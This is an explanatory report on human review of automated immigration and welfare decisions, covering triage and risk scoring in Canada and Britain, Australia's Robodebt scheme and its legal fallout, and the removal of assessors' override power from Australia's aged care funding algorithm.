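# Human review of automated immigration and benefits decisions: what the failures and audits show

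## How does software sort and decide visa and benefit cases?

Immigration and welfare agencies decide millions of claims, and many use software for part of the work. The software may only check that a form is complete, or it may grant a visa or stop a payment. This is usually called automated decision-making, which means using software to make an official decision or carry out a step towards one, whether by fixed rules or by a model learned from data. Governments that adopt it generally promise that a person stays in charge, and "human review" is the loose term for what that person does.

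Automated decision-making predates the current interest in AI. Australian social security law has allowed computer programs to make decisions since 2001. By 2024, 46 pieces of federal legislation had similar provisions, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Use of automated decision-making by government* (2024), and most federal systems were fairly simple ones that applied written rules.

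Much of the evidence about human review comes from Australia, the Netherlands and Canada. Australia's Robodebt scheme used software to calculate debts that many welfare recipients did not owe. The policy researcher Laura Davy notes in *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care* that the debt notices went out without human involvement in individual cases. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters and demanded their benefits back. Canada's immigration department uses software for triage, which means sorting cases into groups that get different treatment. It speeds up routine visa applications and sends the rest to officers.

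### One claim, from submission to appeal

Ana, an invented claimant, rents a flat, works irregular hours in a café and applies online for a benefit that tops up low pay. Software can act on her claim before any official sees it. It can check that she has filled in every field, then fetch facts about her, such as by matching her name and address against tax records. Matching goes wrong easily. The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) describes a visit to a British service centre where staff could enter an address in several formats, which made it harder to match records for the same person.

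The next step is triage, in which a tool puts Ana's claim in a group, such as claims simple enough for quick approval or claims that need an experienced official. Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada's *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications* gives the example of a study permit application from someone under 21 who has sent every required document and has nothing adverse on file. The department would class that application as less complex and assign it accordingly.

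Software can also give a case a risk score, which estimates how likely it is to be wrong, fraudulent or refused. The agency uses these scores to choose which cases to check. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions has done this since May 2022 with requests for advances on Universal Credit, the country's main working-age benefit. If a request scores above a threshold, the department pauses payment until a caseworker has looked at it.

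If Ana's claim passes screening, software can calculate her award from her earnings and rent and draft the letter telling her the result. In some systems it also makes the decision. She may then ask for a review or go to a tribunal, where a person considers the claim again.

Agencies distinguish decision support, where software informs an official, from an automated decision, where the software's output is the decision. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* defines full automation as a system making the decision about a client on its own, and partial automation as any contribution to the decision, even a score or summary that an officer sees. The directive does not cover plain calculations, although a wrong calculation can do as much harm as a wrong prediction.

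In practice, there is no sharp line between software that assists a decision and software that makes it. The Attorney-General's Department lists several arrangements in which a human signs the decision. They range from the computer only extracting data to the computer recommending a decision, which the official signs without any significant analysis of their own. If Ana's caseworker works in that last way, the software has in effect decided her claim.

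Ana also cannot tell from a name on the decision whether anyone read her file. Under Australian drafting guidance, the Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Automated decision making* (2025), a law that authorises automated decisions must nominate a responsible person, usually a minister or someone senior in the agency. The law then typically treats the software's decision as that person's own, which makes them accountable for it.

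### Fixed rules and learned models

A fixed-rule system follows "if this, then that" instructions that people wrote. The Attorney-General's Department gives the example of a payment open to anyone over 18. The program reads the applicant's age from an identity document and approves the payment if the applicant is over 18. A learned model works from examples. If the law allows a payment for a "charitable purpose", developers can train a model on earlier applications and officials' decisions on them, and the model then infers whether a new application qualifies.

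Fixed rules and learned models fail in different ways. A patient reader can check a fixed rule against the statute, but if the rule misstates the law, the error applies to every claimant it covers. A rule can also be too rigid, applying preset criteria where the law requires judgement about an individual. A learned model carries forward any bias in the past decisions it learned from, and even its programmers may be unable to explain a particular result. Zajko (2023), in *Automated Government Benefits and Welfare Surveillance*, observes that simple rules suit many kinds of eligibility screening, while machine learning is good at finding patterns, which is why agencies have turned to it to detect fraud. Zajko also argues that problems in welfare administration such as constant suspicion of claimants and opaque decisions long predate AI.

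Real systems mix the two. Canada's immigration department uses machine learning to find patterns in old files, then turns them into if-then rules that lawyers, policy staff, migration officers and data analysts examine before use. The system cannot adopt new rules on its own. Human decisions feed more directly into the British advances model, since the department gives it the outcomes of caseworkers' reviews.

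### Where people can check the software

People can intervene at four points, and officials tend to use the word "review" for all of them.

Agency staff can approve the rules before the software processes any claims. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision-making* (2025), a guide for Australian agencies, recommends tagging each rule with the section of the Act it came from, so that someone can compare the two. It also recommends that policy staff take part in test cases, because programmers can code a correct rule incorrectly. An approved rule can also become wrong when the law changes. In August 2025 the Ombudsman reported on automatic decisions to cancel income support without considering the job seeker's circumstances. The International Ombudsman Institute's *AUSTRALIA* (2025), a notice of that report, describes the problem in its headline as "when the law is changed but the system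 isn't".

In case-level review, a person examines an individual case before or after the software's output takes effect. The reviewer's main power is the override, a decision to depart from that output. For example, a Canadian officer can overturn the tool's finding that a visitor is eligible. The override rate is the share of cases in which reviewers override the software.

The main threat to case-level review is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The Attorney-General's Department lists it among the risks of automation, along with the loss of skill in staff who no longer decide cases themselves. Davy argues that people defer to algorithmic outputs because they look neutral, which makes people's own judgement seem biased by comparison. The British department tries to prevent this by removing the risk score from each referral and mixing high-risk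 cases with a control group, and caseworkers do not know whether the model generated a given referral. Caseworkers who cannot see the score have less to defer to, though the referral itself may still be a hint.

An appeal brings in a new decision-maker, but only if the claimant asks for one, and it helps to know that a computer was involved. Figures in the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner's *Australian Information Commissioner highlights improved transparency and integrity for government agencies* imply that people often cannot know this. Of 23 agencies, four disclosed in their published operational information that they used automated decision-making, and two more probably used it without disclosing it there. The office could not tell whether the other 17 used it. Appeals are also slow to expose a fault that affects everyone, a lesson the Attorney-General's Department drew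 from Robodebt, where considerable harm built up before individual challenges could stop it. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Automated decision making* (2026) leaves drafters to resolve whether a claimant can appeal against a decision that an official substitutes for the system's.

Finally, auditors can examine the whole system. System-level oversight consists of audit, legal clearance, testing, monitoring and the power to switch the software off. A basic audit tool is the quality-assurance sample, in which people decide a random set of cases again in full to test the software's results. Audits can reveal patterns that a caseworker handling a single case could not notice. When the British department analysed its advances model for 2024-25, it found that the model referred claimants aged 45 and over, and people who were not UK nationals, out of proportion to the fraud that caseworkers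 then confirmed.

### Why agencies automate

The most obvious reason to use software is the volume of cases. The Department for Work and Pensions pays around 24.3 million people, according to its *Fraud and error in the benefit system* (2026). Canada finalised 1,530,125 visitor visa applications in the first seven months of 2026 and still had 327,980 open at the end of July, according to Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada's *Key numbers on Canadian immigration* (2026).

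Thorough human review is expensive on that scale. In Britain's Targeted Case Review, staff check existing Universal Credit claims, ask for evidence and interview claimants by telephone. The National Audit Office found that each reviewer completed about one case a day in 2024-25, and its figures for an outside contractor work out at roughly £270 a case. Reviewing every claim this way would delay payments to honest people who need the money.

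Another motive is to reduce fraud. The department estimates that it overpaid £9.9 billion in 2025-26, or 3.2% of benefit spending, and attributes £6.8 billion of that to fraud.

The National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026) attributes £1.1 billion in overpayments and £1.2 billion in underpayments for the same year to official error, meaning mistakes and delays by the authorities. The underpayments deserve as much notice as the fraud, because people did not get money they were owed. In February 2026, a parliamentary committee told the department to look beyond claimants' behaviour and improve its own, as Dunton reported in *DWP urged to target staff mistakes in fraud-and-error crackdown* (2026).

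Software seems well suited to catching some of these errors. The department overpaid an estimated £62 million because it did not account for income from other benefits, and the National Audit Office has pointed out that in some such cases the department already had the information in its own records.

Human officials may not consider each case carefully either. In 2004 an Australian advisory council said officials get complex legislation wrong because of ambiguous and often-amended law, high staff turnover, pressure of work and too little training. The Attorney-General's Department still relies on that list. Under those conditions two officials can easily reach different results on the same facts, so Ana's award would depend on who opened her file. Good software would treat similar cases the same way and might give her an answer the same day.

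That is a strong case, but the British error figures come from offices that already run on computers, some of them outdated, so they do not measure how often unaided people would make mistakes. Consistent decisions are also only as good as the rule the software applies. Davy, writing about a scoring tool in Australian aged care, points out that a standard can treat everyone identically and still be unfair to people whose needs do not fit its categories.

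### What the reviewer contributes, in numbers

Suppose an agency receives 100,000 claims, of which 2,000 are wrong. Its tool flags 5,000 for review, and 800 of those are wrong. This is good screening, because 16% of the flagged claims are wrong, compared with 2% of all claims, so the tool does eight times better than picking at random. The British department found its advances model about three times better than a random control group. The other 4,200 flagged claims in the example are false positives, meaning correct claims or honest applicants that the software flags as wrong or risky.

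What happens to those 4,200 people depends on the reviewers. If reviewers clear 90% of them, 420 people wrongly lose money. If reviewers clear only 20%, the number is 3,360. The tool and the claims are the same in both cases, and the harm differs by a factor of eight. The number harmed is a product:

honest claims × share flagged × share of those not cleared

Careful reviewers would fail to clear about 420 of the honest people the tool flags (98,000 × 4.3% × 10%). Because the terms multiply, halving the tool's false positives reduces this number as much as halving the rate at which reviewers fail to clear honest people. To get from 3,360 to 420 by improving the model alone, an agency with the poor reviewers would have to cut false positives from 4,200 to 525 while still catching the same 800 wrong claims.

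The sum leaves out what happens to the 800 wrong claims, which matters because a reviewer who cleared every claim would harm no honest claimant but would make the tool pointless. It also leaves out the burden of review on people who are cleared. Someone whose request for an advance goes to a caseworker must find extra evidence, and the median delay is a day. In Targeted Case Review, claimants have two weeks to send evidence and risk having their payments suspended if they miss the deadline. That programme completed 924,000 reviews in 2024-25 and found something wrong in about 20% of them, so about 740,000 reviews were of claims with nothing to correct. A random sample of claims had a higher error rate, 24%, but the department says the two rates are hard to compare because the programme looks for larger errors, while the random check counts any error above 10p.

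Reviewers also affect how accurate the tool appears to be. The British department judges the fairness of its advances model partly by the share of flags that caseworkers confirm as fraud. If the invented agency used a similar measure, and its reviewers confirmed the flags on all 800 claims that really were wrong, the careful reviewers would confirm 1,220 of the 5,000 flags, or 24%, and the careless ones 4,160, or 83%. Managers who looked only at confirmations would think the tool far better in the office where reviewers had nearly stopped checking it. If they retrained the model on those outcomes, they would build the reviewers' mistakes into the next version's training data. To find the true figure, the agency would need to have a quality-assurance sample decided again by people who had not seen the flag or the first reviewer's answer.

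## What went wrong in Robodebt?

Robodebt, Australia's scheme for recovering welfare overpayments, began as a pilot in 2015 and closed in June 2020. The Department of Human Services compared people's tax records with the earnings they had declared while receiving benefits, then turned many of the mismatches into debts, often using an inaccurate and unlawful calculation. The law professor Terry Carney counts 794,000 unfounded debts against 526,000 people (Carney (2026), in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*).

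Most of the evidence comes from the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes. The people building the scheme worked for the Department of Human Services, which paid benefits and recovered debts. The lawyers who first saw the problem worked for the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for policy and the legislation.

### From a tax record to a debt collector

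The scheme started with 866,857 mismatches from three past financial years, the earliest being 2010-11. The Royal Commission's account of the process, quoted in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, runs roughly as follows:

1. The tax office supplied the income that employers had reported for a person, and software compared it with what that person had declared to the department.
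2. If the two differed, the department told the person to go online and explain.
3. If the person did not reply, agreed with the tax figure or failed to explain the difference, the software divided the employer's figure evenly among the fortnights in the period. This is income averaging.
4. Wherever the averaged income was high enough to reduce that fortnight's benefit, the department assumed it had paid too much. It demanded the total back and could add a 10% penalty.
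5. The department deducted the money from current benefits or made former recipients agree to repay it. It sent debt collectors after people who did not respond, and it could take their tax refunds.

The department could also order a bank to hand over someone's savings, and software generated most of these orders. Felicity de Somerville, a former nurse, had already agreed to a payment plan when the department took A$11,500 from her account without warning in 2017, according to Canberra Daily's *Revealed* (2026).

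This process reversed the burden of proof. People had to disprove debts that the department had not established, sometimes with payslips from five years earlier that they had no reason to keep.

Human Services had matched data with the tax office for years before Robodebt, but it used the matches differently. According to *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*, a speech by an Australian judge (Kyrou, 2024), compliance officers used to pick out the files with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment, and they often asked the recipient and the employer for more information. They rarely used averaging, and when they did, they usually had the recipient's agreement and some other evidence that the income had been steady.

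Officers had reviewed about 20,000 files a year this way. The Royal Commission thought those reviews had probably already found most of the overpayments for those years. Robodebt went back through the files that officers had not chosen to review, where real overpayments were likely to be scarcer. It also dropped the inquiries that would have shown which overpayments were real.

### A false debt, worked through

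Suppose a labourer earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses the job and spends the other 13 fortnights of the year on benefit. Under invented benefit rules, a recipient can earn A$100 a fortnight without losing any benefit, then loses 50 cents of benefit for each extra dollar. The labourer truthfully declares no income for each fortnight on benefit and owes nothing.

The tax record shows A$26,000. If the employer has reported the job as lasting all year, the software spreads that sum over 26 fortnights and gets A$1,000 in each, including the 13 when the labourer had no work. For each of those 13 it calculates:

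(A$1,000 − A$100) × 0.5 = A$450 overpaid

The debt comes to A$5,850 over 13 fortnights, and a 10% penalty would raise the demand to A$6,435. Either a final payslip or the correct dates of employment would show that the debt is false. With the correct dates, the A$26,000 would be averaged over only the 13 fortnights of work, which gives A$2,000 in each and nothing in the fortnights on benefit.

Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earned A$1,000 every fortnight. It goes wrong for people whose earnings vary, such as students and casual workers, and most recipients had irregular incomes. It can also miss or understate a real overpayment. The Royal Commission found that the debts had no lawful basis, but some recipients may still have been overpaid.

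### The warnings before launch

Staff at Human Services and Social Services had the facts they needed to stop the scheme before it started. According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023), compliance staff at Human Services proposed averaging in June 2014, relying on a legal provision they had misread, which allowed averaging only in particular circumstances. Later that year, a lawyer at Social Services advised that debts calculated by averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. Human Services also found in its own 2014 analysis that just over 95% of debts calculated by averaging differed from the amounts its staff worked out by hand. That figure includes small differences, but it should have worried anyone planning to send out hundreds of thousands of debts.

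In January 2015 Social Services told Human Services that the proposal needed a change in the law. In response, Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, removed the references to averaging and new legislation from a draft brief. The final brief, which the Social Services minister Scott Morrison signed in February, did say that the law would have to change. But the proposal that went to Cabinet in March stated that there would be "no change to how income is assessed or overpayments calculated". The Royal Commission found that Morrison had allowed Cabinet to be misled, because he did not ask why the legal advice seemed to have reversed.

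A pilot in May and June 2015 gave the department another reason to stop. About 60% of the 2,600 recipients in the pilot did not respond. The department averaged the income of people who did not respond, so the Royal Commission concluded that a full-scale scheme with the same response rate would produce debts that were probably inaccurate in 60% of cases. Officials drafted a brief on the pilot for the head of the department, Kathryn Campbell, but according to an email, it would not go to her.

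The government had budgeted for A$4.77 billion in savings. Officials told the Royal Commission about intense pressure to deliver and a fear of passing on bad news. The scheme saved about A$406 million but cost A$971 million, a net loss of A$565 million.

### What staff did in the more manual versions

Despite its name, Robodebt involved many people. Staff ran reviews by hand from July 2015 while developers built the online system, and the department's use of averaging rose dramatically even during this manual phase. The online version went live in July 2016. Its designers hoped to remove staff from most cases, but it worked so badly that the department had to hire many temporary workers to deal with enquiries. From 2018 the department also used labour-hire workers.

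In early 2017, after many public complaints, the human services minister, Alan Tudge, had the department require a staff member to act before the system could calculate a debt by averaging. The department also suspended averaging for some unfinished reviews until that August.

Most of the reviews came after the original online version of the scheme was replaced. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023) lists 220,439 reviews under the original version and 928,751, or about 81% of the total, under the two versions that replaced it. Between 52% and 66% of debts in the financial years from 2017-18 to 2019-20 involved averaging.

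The changes may have helped some people. About 80% of the letters from the second half of 2016 led to a debt once the department had finished its review. Under the version that began in February 2017, about 52% of the people who got a letter ended up with a debt. But the two figures may not count cases in the same way, and the department changed several things at once, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement, if any, came from the manual step.

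Repeating the calculation by hand would not reveal the mistake in the labourer's file. An officer would find A$26,000, divide it by 26, apply the benefit rules and arrive at A$5,850, just as the software did. To discover the mistake, the officer would have to look at a payslip or contact the employer, and the scheme had left that to the recipient. A worker at Centrelink, the department's payments service, went to the press alleging that officers could not even check the system's results against evidence that recipients or employers had already provided.

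The same worker listed errors that a careful reviewer could have caught without questioning averaging. For example, the system sometimes counted income twice because it had not identified an employer correctly. If managers had allowed it, reviewers could have protected some recipients from bad data even while applying the unlawful rule. To protect anyone from the rule itself, they would have had to refuse to apply it or do the old investigation again.

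Some staff questioned the rule. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, raised concerns with her supervisor and more senior managers in 2016, then emailed Campbell in January 2017. The Royal Commission found that Campbell failed to engage with her concerns. It cautioned that the staff who gave evidence may not have been typical, so it is unclear how many officers saw the problem, but managers could have learned of it from their own frontline staff.

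The department offered help from staff to people it had marked as vulnerable, but many did not qualify. It treated the markers for released prisoners and people with major caring responsibilities as irrelevant, and for at least part of the scheme it ignored markers that had expired. The Royal Commission heard from the mothers of two young men who died by suicide after being caught up in the scheme. The department had known since 2015 that one of the men had depression and suicidal thoughts, and should have put a marker on his file.

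### Why hundreds of tribunal rulings did not stop it

Anyone who disputed a debt could take it to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, where a member considered the case and its evidence afresh. According to Kyrou, the tribunal's first tier questioned the legal basis for averaging in 431 decisions between 2016 and 2022 and accepted it in about 114. Human review often worked at this stage, since members rejected the method in nearly four out of five of these cases.

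But 545 decisions is only about one for every 1,450 of the 794,000 debts. The people least able to reply to the department's letters were presumably also unlikely to appeal.

The department chose not to apply the tribunal's rulings to everyone else. In March 2017 Carney, who now writes about Robodebt, held as a tribunal member that averaged tax data could not prove a debt. He had put specific legal questions to the department and invited it to the hearing, but it did not attend, and its written submissions did not address whether averaging was lawful. Its lawyers then concluded that they had no grounds to challenge his decision, but the department did not tell the tribunal about the decision in later cases.

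The tribunal did not publish first-tier decisions, so other recipients had no way to find this one. An appeal to the second tier would usually have produced a published ruling. In May 2018 someone at the department recommended against an appeal, warning that it would put averaging "squarely into the public arena". The department accepted defeat in individual cases and could therefore keep using the method on everyone else.

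### How officials misled the Ombudsman

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, was better placed to examine the whole scheme. The office opened an inquiry in early 2017 and asked whether the scheme was lawful.

Social Services still had legal advice from 2014 that averaging was inconsistent with the legislation. Officials did not mention it when they met the Ombudsman's staff on 16 January. They then obtained new advice from one of the lawyers who had worked on the 2014 advice, and it defended using averaging as a last resort. The Royal Commission found the new advice wrong and thought its author probably knew it was wrong. In February Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, decided to withhold the 2014 advice.

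The Ombudsman's office had meanwhile received Morrison's 2015 brief from Human Services and asked about its reference to new legislation. On 1 March Social Services finally sent both pieces of legal advice, but falsely explained that Human Services had changed the process to address the earlier concerns. The Ombudsman accepted the department's assurance that the scheme was lawful. The Ombudsman's report, published in April, recommended improvements to planning and communication. Ministers and officials cited it for the next two years to defend the scheme.

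The Ombudsman's staff had the right document but failed at system-level oversight. They could have sought an independent legal opinion instead of relying on the agency under investigation. They had another chance in 2019, when a draft follow-up report included a section on legality. Renée Leon, by then the head of Human Services, told the Ombudsman that the legal position was "not uncertain", and the section was removed. The Royal Commission found her statement misleading.

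Officials also avoided creating new evidence. In 2018 Social Services paid the law firm Clayton Utz for advice on averaging, received a draft and never had it finalised. The scheme kept raising debts for more than a year afterwards.

### The court cases and settlements

A lawsuit finally forced the government to examine the law. Ms Masterton, a benefits recipient, challenged her debt in the Federal Court in February 2019. Human Services recalculated the debt within days, and the government tried to avoid a ruling on whether averaging was lawful. In March, its own solicitors said in draft advice that she had good prospects of winning. The department then took five months to brief the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, who gave an opinion in September.

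Deanna Amato had brought a similar case in June. In October the government's barristers advised it that, given the Solicitor-General's opinion, it had no properly arguable defence. The government announced on 19 November that it would stop raising debts based solely on averaging. Eight days later the court made its order in *Amato v Commonwealth*. Carney explains that an average cannot show what someone earned in a particular fortnight, so a debt decision based on it lacks evidence and is "irrational" in the legal sense.

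A class action, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth*, began on the day of the November announcement. The government settled it in November 2020, on the morning the trial was due to start. By then it had decided to cancel debts that relied on averaging, and it repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people, an average of just under A$2,000 each. Repayments and cancelled debts together came to A$1.751 billion. A further settlement in September 2025 provided A$475 million in compensation and cost the government A$548.5 million in total. Carney puts the combined cost at A$2.4 billion.

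### What happened to the officials and institutions

The Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC). In March 2026 the NACC found that two of them had engaged in serious corrupt conduct: Withnell, for intentionally misleading Social Services officers in 2015, and Wilson, for intentionally misleading the Ombudsman in 2017 (NACC 2026). It cleared the other four, including Morrison and Campbell. Neither Withnell nor Wilson will be referred to prosecutors. The NACC's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* attributes this to insufficient admissible evidence, because a criminal court could not hear key admissions they made during the investigation.

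Morrison welcomed the NACC's finding that he was not corrupt and argued that ministers must be able to rely on their departments' advice, according to Michael West Media's *'Grossly disappointing': robodebt victim's despair*. The finding is consistent with the Royal Commission's criticism of him, because a minister can fail to ask an obvious question without acting corruptly.

A separate Australian Public Service Commission taskforce found that 12 current and former officials had broken the public service code of conduct 97 times. Campbell accounted for 12 of those breaches, according to SBS's *Human services officials breached code of conduct over robodebt, taskforce finds*.

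The government accepted 56 of the Royal Commission's proposals, fully or in principle, and rejected one that would have made Cabinet documents easier to obtain. On automation, the Royal Commission wanted a consistent legal framework, plain explanations of how automated decisions work, publication of the rules and algorithms, and a body to audit them. It also made several proposals in response to how Human Services had escaped scrutiny, including a legal duty on agencies to assist the Ombudsman and publication of important first-tier tribunal decisions.

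The law creating a new tribunal adopted the second idea. It also gave the tribunal power to make an agency attend a hearing and required its president to report systemic problems to ministers. Kyrou argued in 2024 that a tribunal with these powers would have acted on Robodebt by March 2017. That seems plausible, although Kyrou conceded that a department could still settle a test case to avoid a ruling. Carney thinks the reforms restore good ways to correct individual errors but do little about the political and bureaucratic pressures that produce a scheme like this.

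### Was automation to blame?

Researchers agree about the harm Robodebt did but disagree about its causes. In an article cited by Carney, Paul Henman argues that it was "not a techno-failure" and points to a public service too eager to please ministers. Others emphasise how developers built the system and left its users out of the design.

Strong evidence supports Henman's view. The calculation can be done on a pocket calculator, and staff were already using it widely in 2015, before the online system existed. Officials knew of the legal objection and hid it. The Royal Commission concluded that the scheme's unfairness and probable illegality were apparent by the beginning of 2017. If ministers and officials had stopped the scheme then, the 928,751 later reviews would not have taken place.

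Still, automation contributed to the harm. The original online version got through 220,439 reviews in well under a year, about 11 times as many as compliance officers used to complete in a full year. The budgeted savings depended on removing those officers from the process. Software could send letters and seize money too quickly for complaints and appeals to keep up. The old compliance teams would also have harmed people by applying an unlawful rule, but probably far fewer of them.

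The later versions complicate this argument, because the department brought back thousands of hours of human work and the reviews still continued on a huge scale. The department could afford to apply Robodebt to so many people because nobody there had to find out what they had earned. Software made it easier to skip that step, and so did a rule requiring staff to treat silence as agreement.

Illegality, too, is only part of the explanation. Lawyers at Social Services had said that averaging would require a change in the law. If Parliament had made that change in 2015, the labourer's debt would have been lawful, but the department would still have been demanding A$5,850 from someone who had correctly declared their income every fortnight.

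## Why did Australia stop aged care assessors from overruling their software?

Australia's newer home care system starts with far more human effort than Robodebt, in which officials applied a formula without finding out what people had earned. A trained assessor interviews an older person, for up to three hours in complex cases, and enters the answers into software that sets the person's level of funding. Since 1 November 2025, assessors have had to accept that level even when it looks wrong to them.

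Assessors use software called the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT) to assess older people for Support at Home, a federal programme that pays for care in their own homes. The aged care minister, Sam Rae, expects about half a million assessments this year, according to The Weekly Times' *Minister defends algorithm as watchdog finds unfair outcomes* (2026).

### From an interview to a funding level

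The assessor visits or telephones the person. Officials told a Senate inquiry that about 24% of assessments took place by phone, according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*. The assessor works through a questionnaire and uses whichever of 11 standard clinical tests seem relevant. The assessor can also type notes. The algorithm doesn't use them, but they are there for the assessor to use later when writing the person's care plan.

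Papers released under freedom of information law, among them the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Dot points on override*, describe a calculation with three layers:

1. It rates what the person is able to do.
2. It takes account of how far existing help already meets the person's needs.
3. It adjusts for "compounding factors", which make one person's situation more complex than that of someone with similar abilities and help.

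The third layer is a set of regression equations, which are formulas that analysts fit to data, so the tool combines fixed rules with a small statistical model. It assigns the person one of eight levels of ongoing Support at Home funding or a place in a separate home support programme, or determines that they qualify for neither. Another algorithm sets the person's priority, which affects how long they wait for the money.

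A second official, the assessment delegate, then decides the funding level under the Aged Care Act. The delegate must follow criteria in the Aged Care Rules, and the department interprets those criteria as not allowing any level other than the algorithm's. Julia Atkinson, a department official, told senators that the delegate's decision consisted of running the algorithm and confirming that the answers described the person accurately. David Pocock, an independent senator, asked what the delegate was for. The delegate can check the inputs but is legally responsible for an outcome that neither the delegate nor the assessor chose.

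The relevant rule does not mention overriding, as Scarr (2026) pointed out in *Senate Speech*. Scarr sat on the committee that examined the rules and said nobody had suggested to it that guidelines would forbid an override. The department may still have read the rule correctly, because a rule that fixes the criteria for every level leaves a delegate no choice. But parliamentarians could easily miss what the rule would do.

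### How the override disappeared

The department began developing the tool in 2020. In 2022 it ran a small trial in which actors played older people and assessors could override the result. A national trial in 2023 collected 22,002 real assessments.

The department hired the consultancy Taylor Fry to review the data from the national trial. Taylor Fry noted that a person might still make the final funding decision, and treated this as an important limit on its opinion. It did not examine whether the system was good enough to work without that person. It also advised that a classification system meant for funding should first run for a period without affecting anyone's funding. Some of the data was also sparse, because assessors rarely used the cognition tests in the first half of the trial and the department had to remind them to.

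The Medical Republic reported that the Senate inquiry heard the decision to remove the override was made in the lead-up to the 2024-25 budget, well over a year before launch. But the senior official it quotes giving that date, Greg Pugh, seems to have been talking about the decision to use an algorithm at all. Asked who removed the override, Pugh said only that the decision was "made by government".

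Assessors found out about the restriction much later. Liao reports in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* that early guidance had promised them an override. The released emails show that officials settled their "dot points on override" on 14 October 2025 and were still discussing example scenarios on 20 October. The department planned to issue the new assessment manual on 31 October, the day before launch. The manual allowed overrides only to recommend residential care or certain short-term programmes, such as end-of-life care. Assessors were not to use an override to move somebody from level 3 to level 4.

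The override function stayed in the software and still prompted assessors for a reason. The department planned to monitor its use and raise any misuse with the organisations that employ assessors, as part of managing their contracts. It also prepared to answer questions about "removing the assessors ability to exercise clinical judgement" by saying that the algorithm was based on data from over 22,000 assessments. Those assessments came from the trial that Taylor Fry had reviewed on the understanding that a person might still make the decision.

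Lynda Henderson, a member of the working group that helped design the tool, called its scoring algorithm "ridiculously simplistic" in remarks that Scarr read to the Senate. She said that disallowing overrides was the worst thing the government did. HelloCare's *Government quietly tweaks aged care algorithm rules, but the fundamental problem remains* (2026) reports that the group had intended the tool to take in assessors' notes and adjustments. HelloCare describes Henderson as an aged care consultant, but a reader commented under the article that she joined the group as a carer. She now receives home care and says her support has shrunk. Her account is good evidence of what the group wanted but weaker evidence of how often the algorithm is wrong.

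### The case for taking it away

Pugh told senators that under the old system, people with similar needs got very different results depending on where they lived and who assessed them. In 2024-25, assessors approved about 20-25% of home care packages at the highest of the four levels then in use, but up to 60% in some jurisdictions. Recipients had accumulated A$4 billion in unspent funds, which Pugh saw as a sign that some packages were larger than needed. Funding is limited, so giving one person more than they need can make others wait longer.

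The regional gap is the government's best evidence. Differences in age and health could explain some of it, but probably not a rate two or three times as high. The unspent money is harder to interpret, because people may save part of a package for an emergency or be unable to find a care worker.

However, the software can only standardise how the rules are applied to the data assessors collect. In the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Radio interview with Minister Rae, ABC Radio National* (2026), Rae called the collection of clinical data subjective and the application of the rules to it objective. The Council of Elders (2026), which advises the government, reported in February that inconsistent training was causing assessments to differ between assessors. If two assessors score the same person differently, the algorithm can turn that difference into different funding. An assessor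 who expects the result to be too low may also be tempted to skew the answers, which would be harder to detect than an override with a written reason.

Rae also credits the automated rules with shorter waits. He says people used to wait as long as 10 months for an assessment and the median is now under a month, but this compares the longest waits under the old system with a typical wait under the new one. The Australian National Audit Office's *Aged Care Single Assessment System* gives an average wait of 53.5 days in October 2025, just before assessors lost the power to override results. Waits probably fell, but by much less than Rae's comparison implies, and it is hard to see why letting assessors change some results would have prevented the fall.

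Rae said that a bill to restore the override would cost A$6-11 billion and add about five months to waiting times. Egan (2026), in *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm*, calls these claims unsubstantiated. Rae also says that the tool fails to capture the needs of only a small number of people. Rae can be right about both the cost and the small number only if assessors would use an override far more often than the government thinks justified. They might, since an assessor who has just met a frail person has an obvious reason to raise the level and little reason to lower it. But the cost would also be high if the tool were setting levels too low for many people.

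### Reviews, complaints and the Ombudsman

An older person who disagrees with a funding level has 28 days to ask the department in writing for a review. Liao reports 989 requests between November 2025 and early June 2026, compared with 170 in the whole of 2024-25. The department had finalised 606 of them. It changed or set aside 132 decisions and upheld 92, while people withdrew 215 requests and another 102 had no legal standing. These figures leave 65 of the finalised requests unaccounted for. Of the 224 decisions the department either upheld or changed, it changed or set aside 59%.

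That is a high rate, but it covers only people who chose to complain, and some may have succeeded because they sent new information. Rae says that the system handled 260,000 assessments between September and March and that only half a percent led to a request for review. The other 99.5% were not necessarily right, because a review can take 90 days and a frail person may not know that an assessor would have chosen a higher level. The rule that binds the delegate presumably also binds the reviewer, in which case a review can correct a wrong answer in the questionnaire but not a bad formula.

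Other complaints are also hard to turn into an error rate. Egan (2026), in *Aged Care Minister responds to concerns over Integrated Assessment Tool algorithm*, reports that one home care provider said 37% of its requests to upgrade clients failed, when virtually none had before November. But the old system may have approved upgrades too easily. The clearest failure was that the tool repeatedly underestimated the urgency of cases of motor neurone disease, which can progress very quickly. On 3 June 2026, the government created a separate priority pathway for people with the disease.

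The Commonwealth Ombudsman began investigating in April. At first the office examined complaints about the tool and not the algorithm, and MND Australia's *Ombudsman probe must go further on Aged Care algorithm* (2026) warned that this could miss the central problem. The Ombudsman's report of 26 October still found that the department had administered the system unreasonably and introduced it without a meaningful risk assessment. According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), it also found that the department had not complied with two of the Robodebt Royal Commission's recommendations, on making automated decisions transparent and on auditing them.

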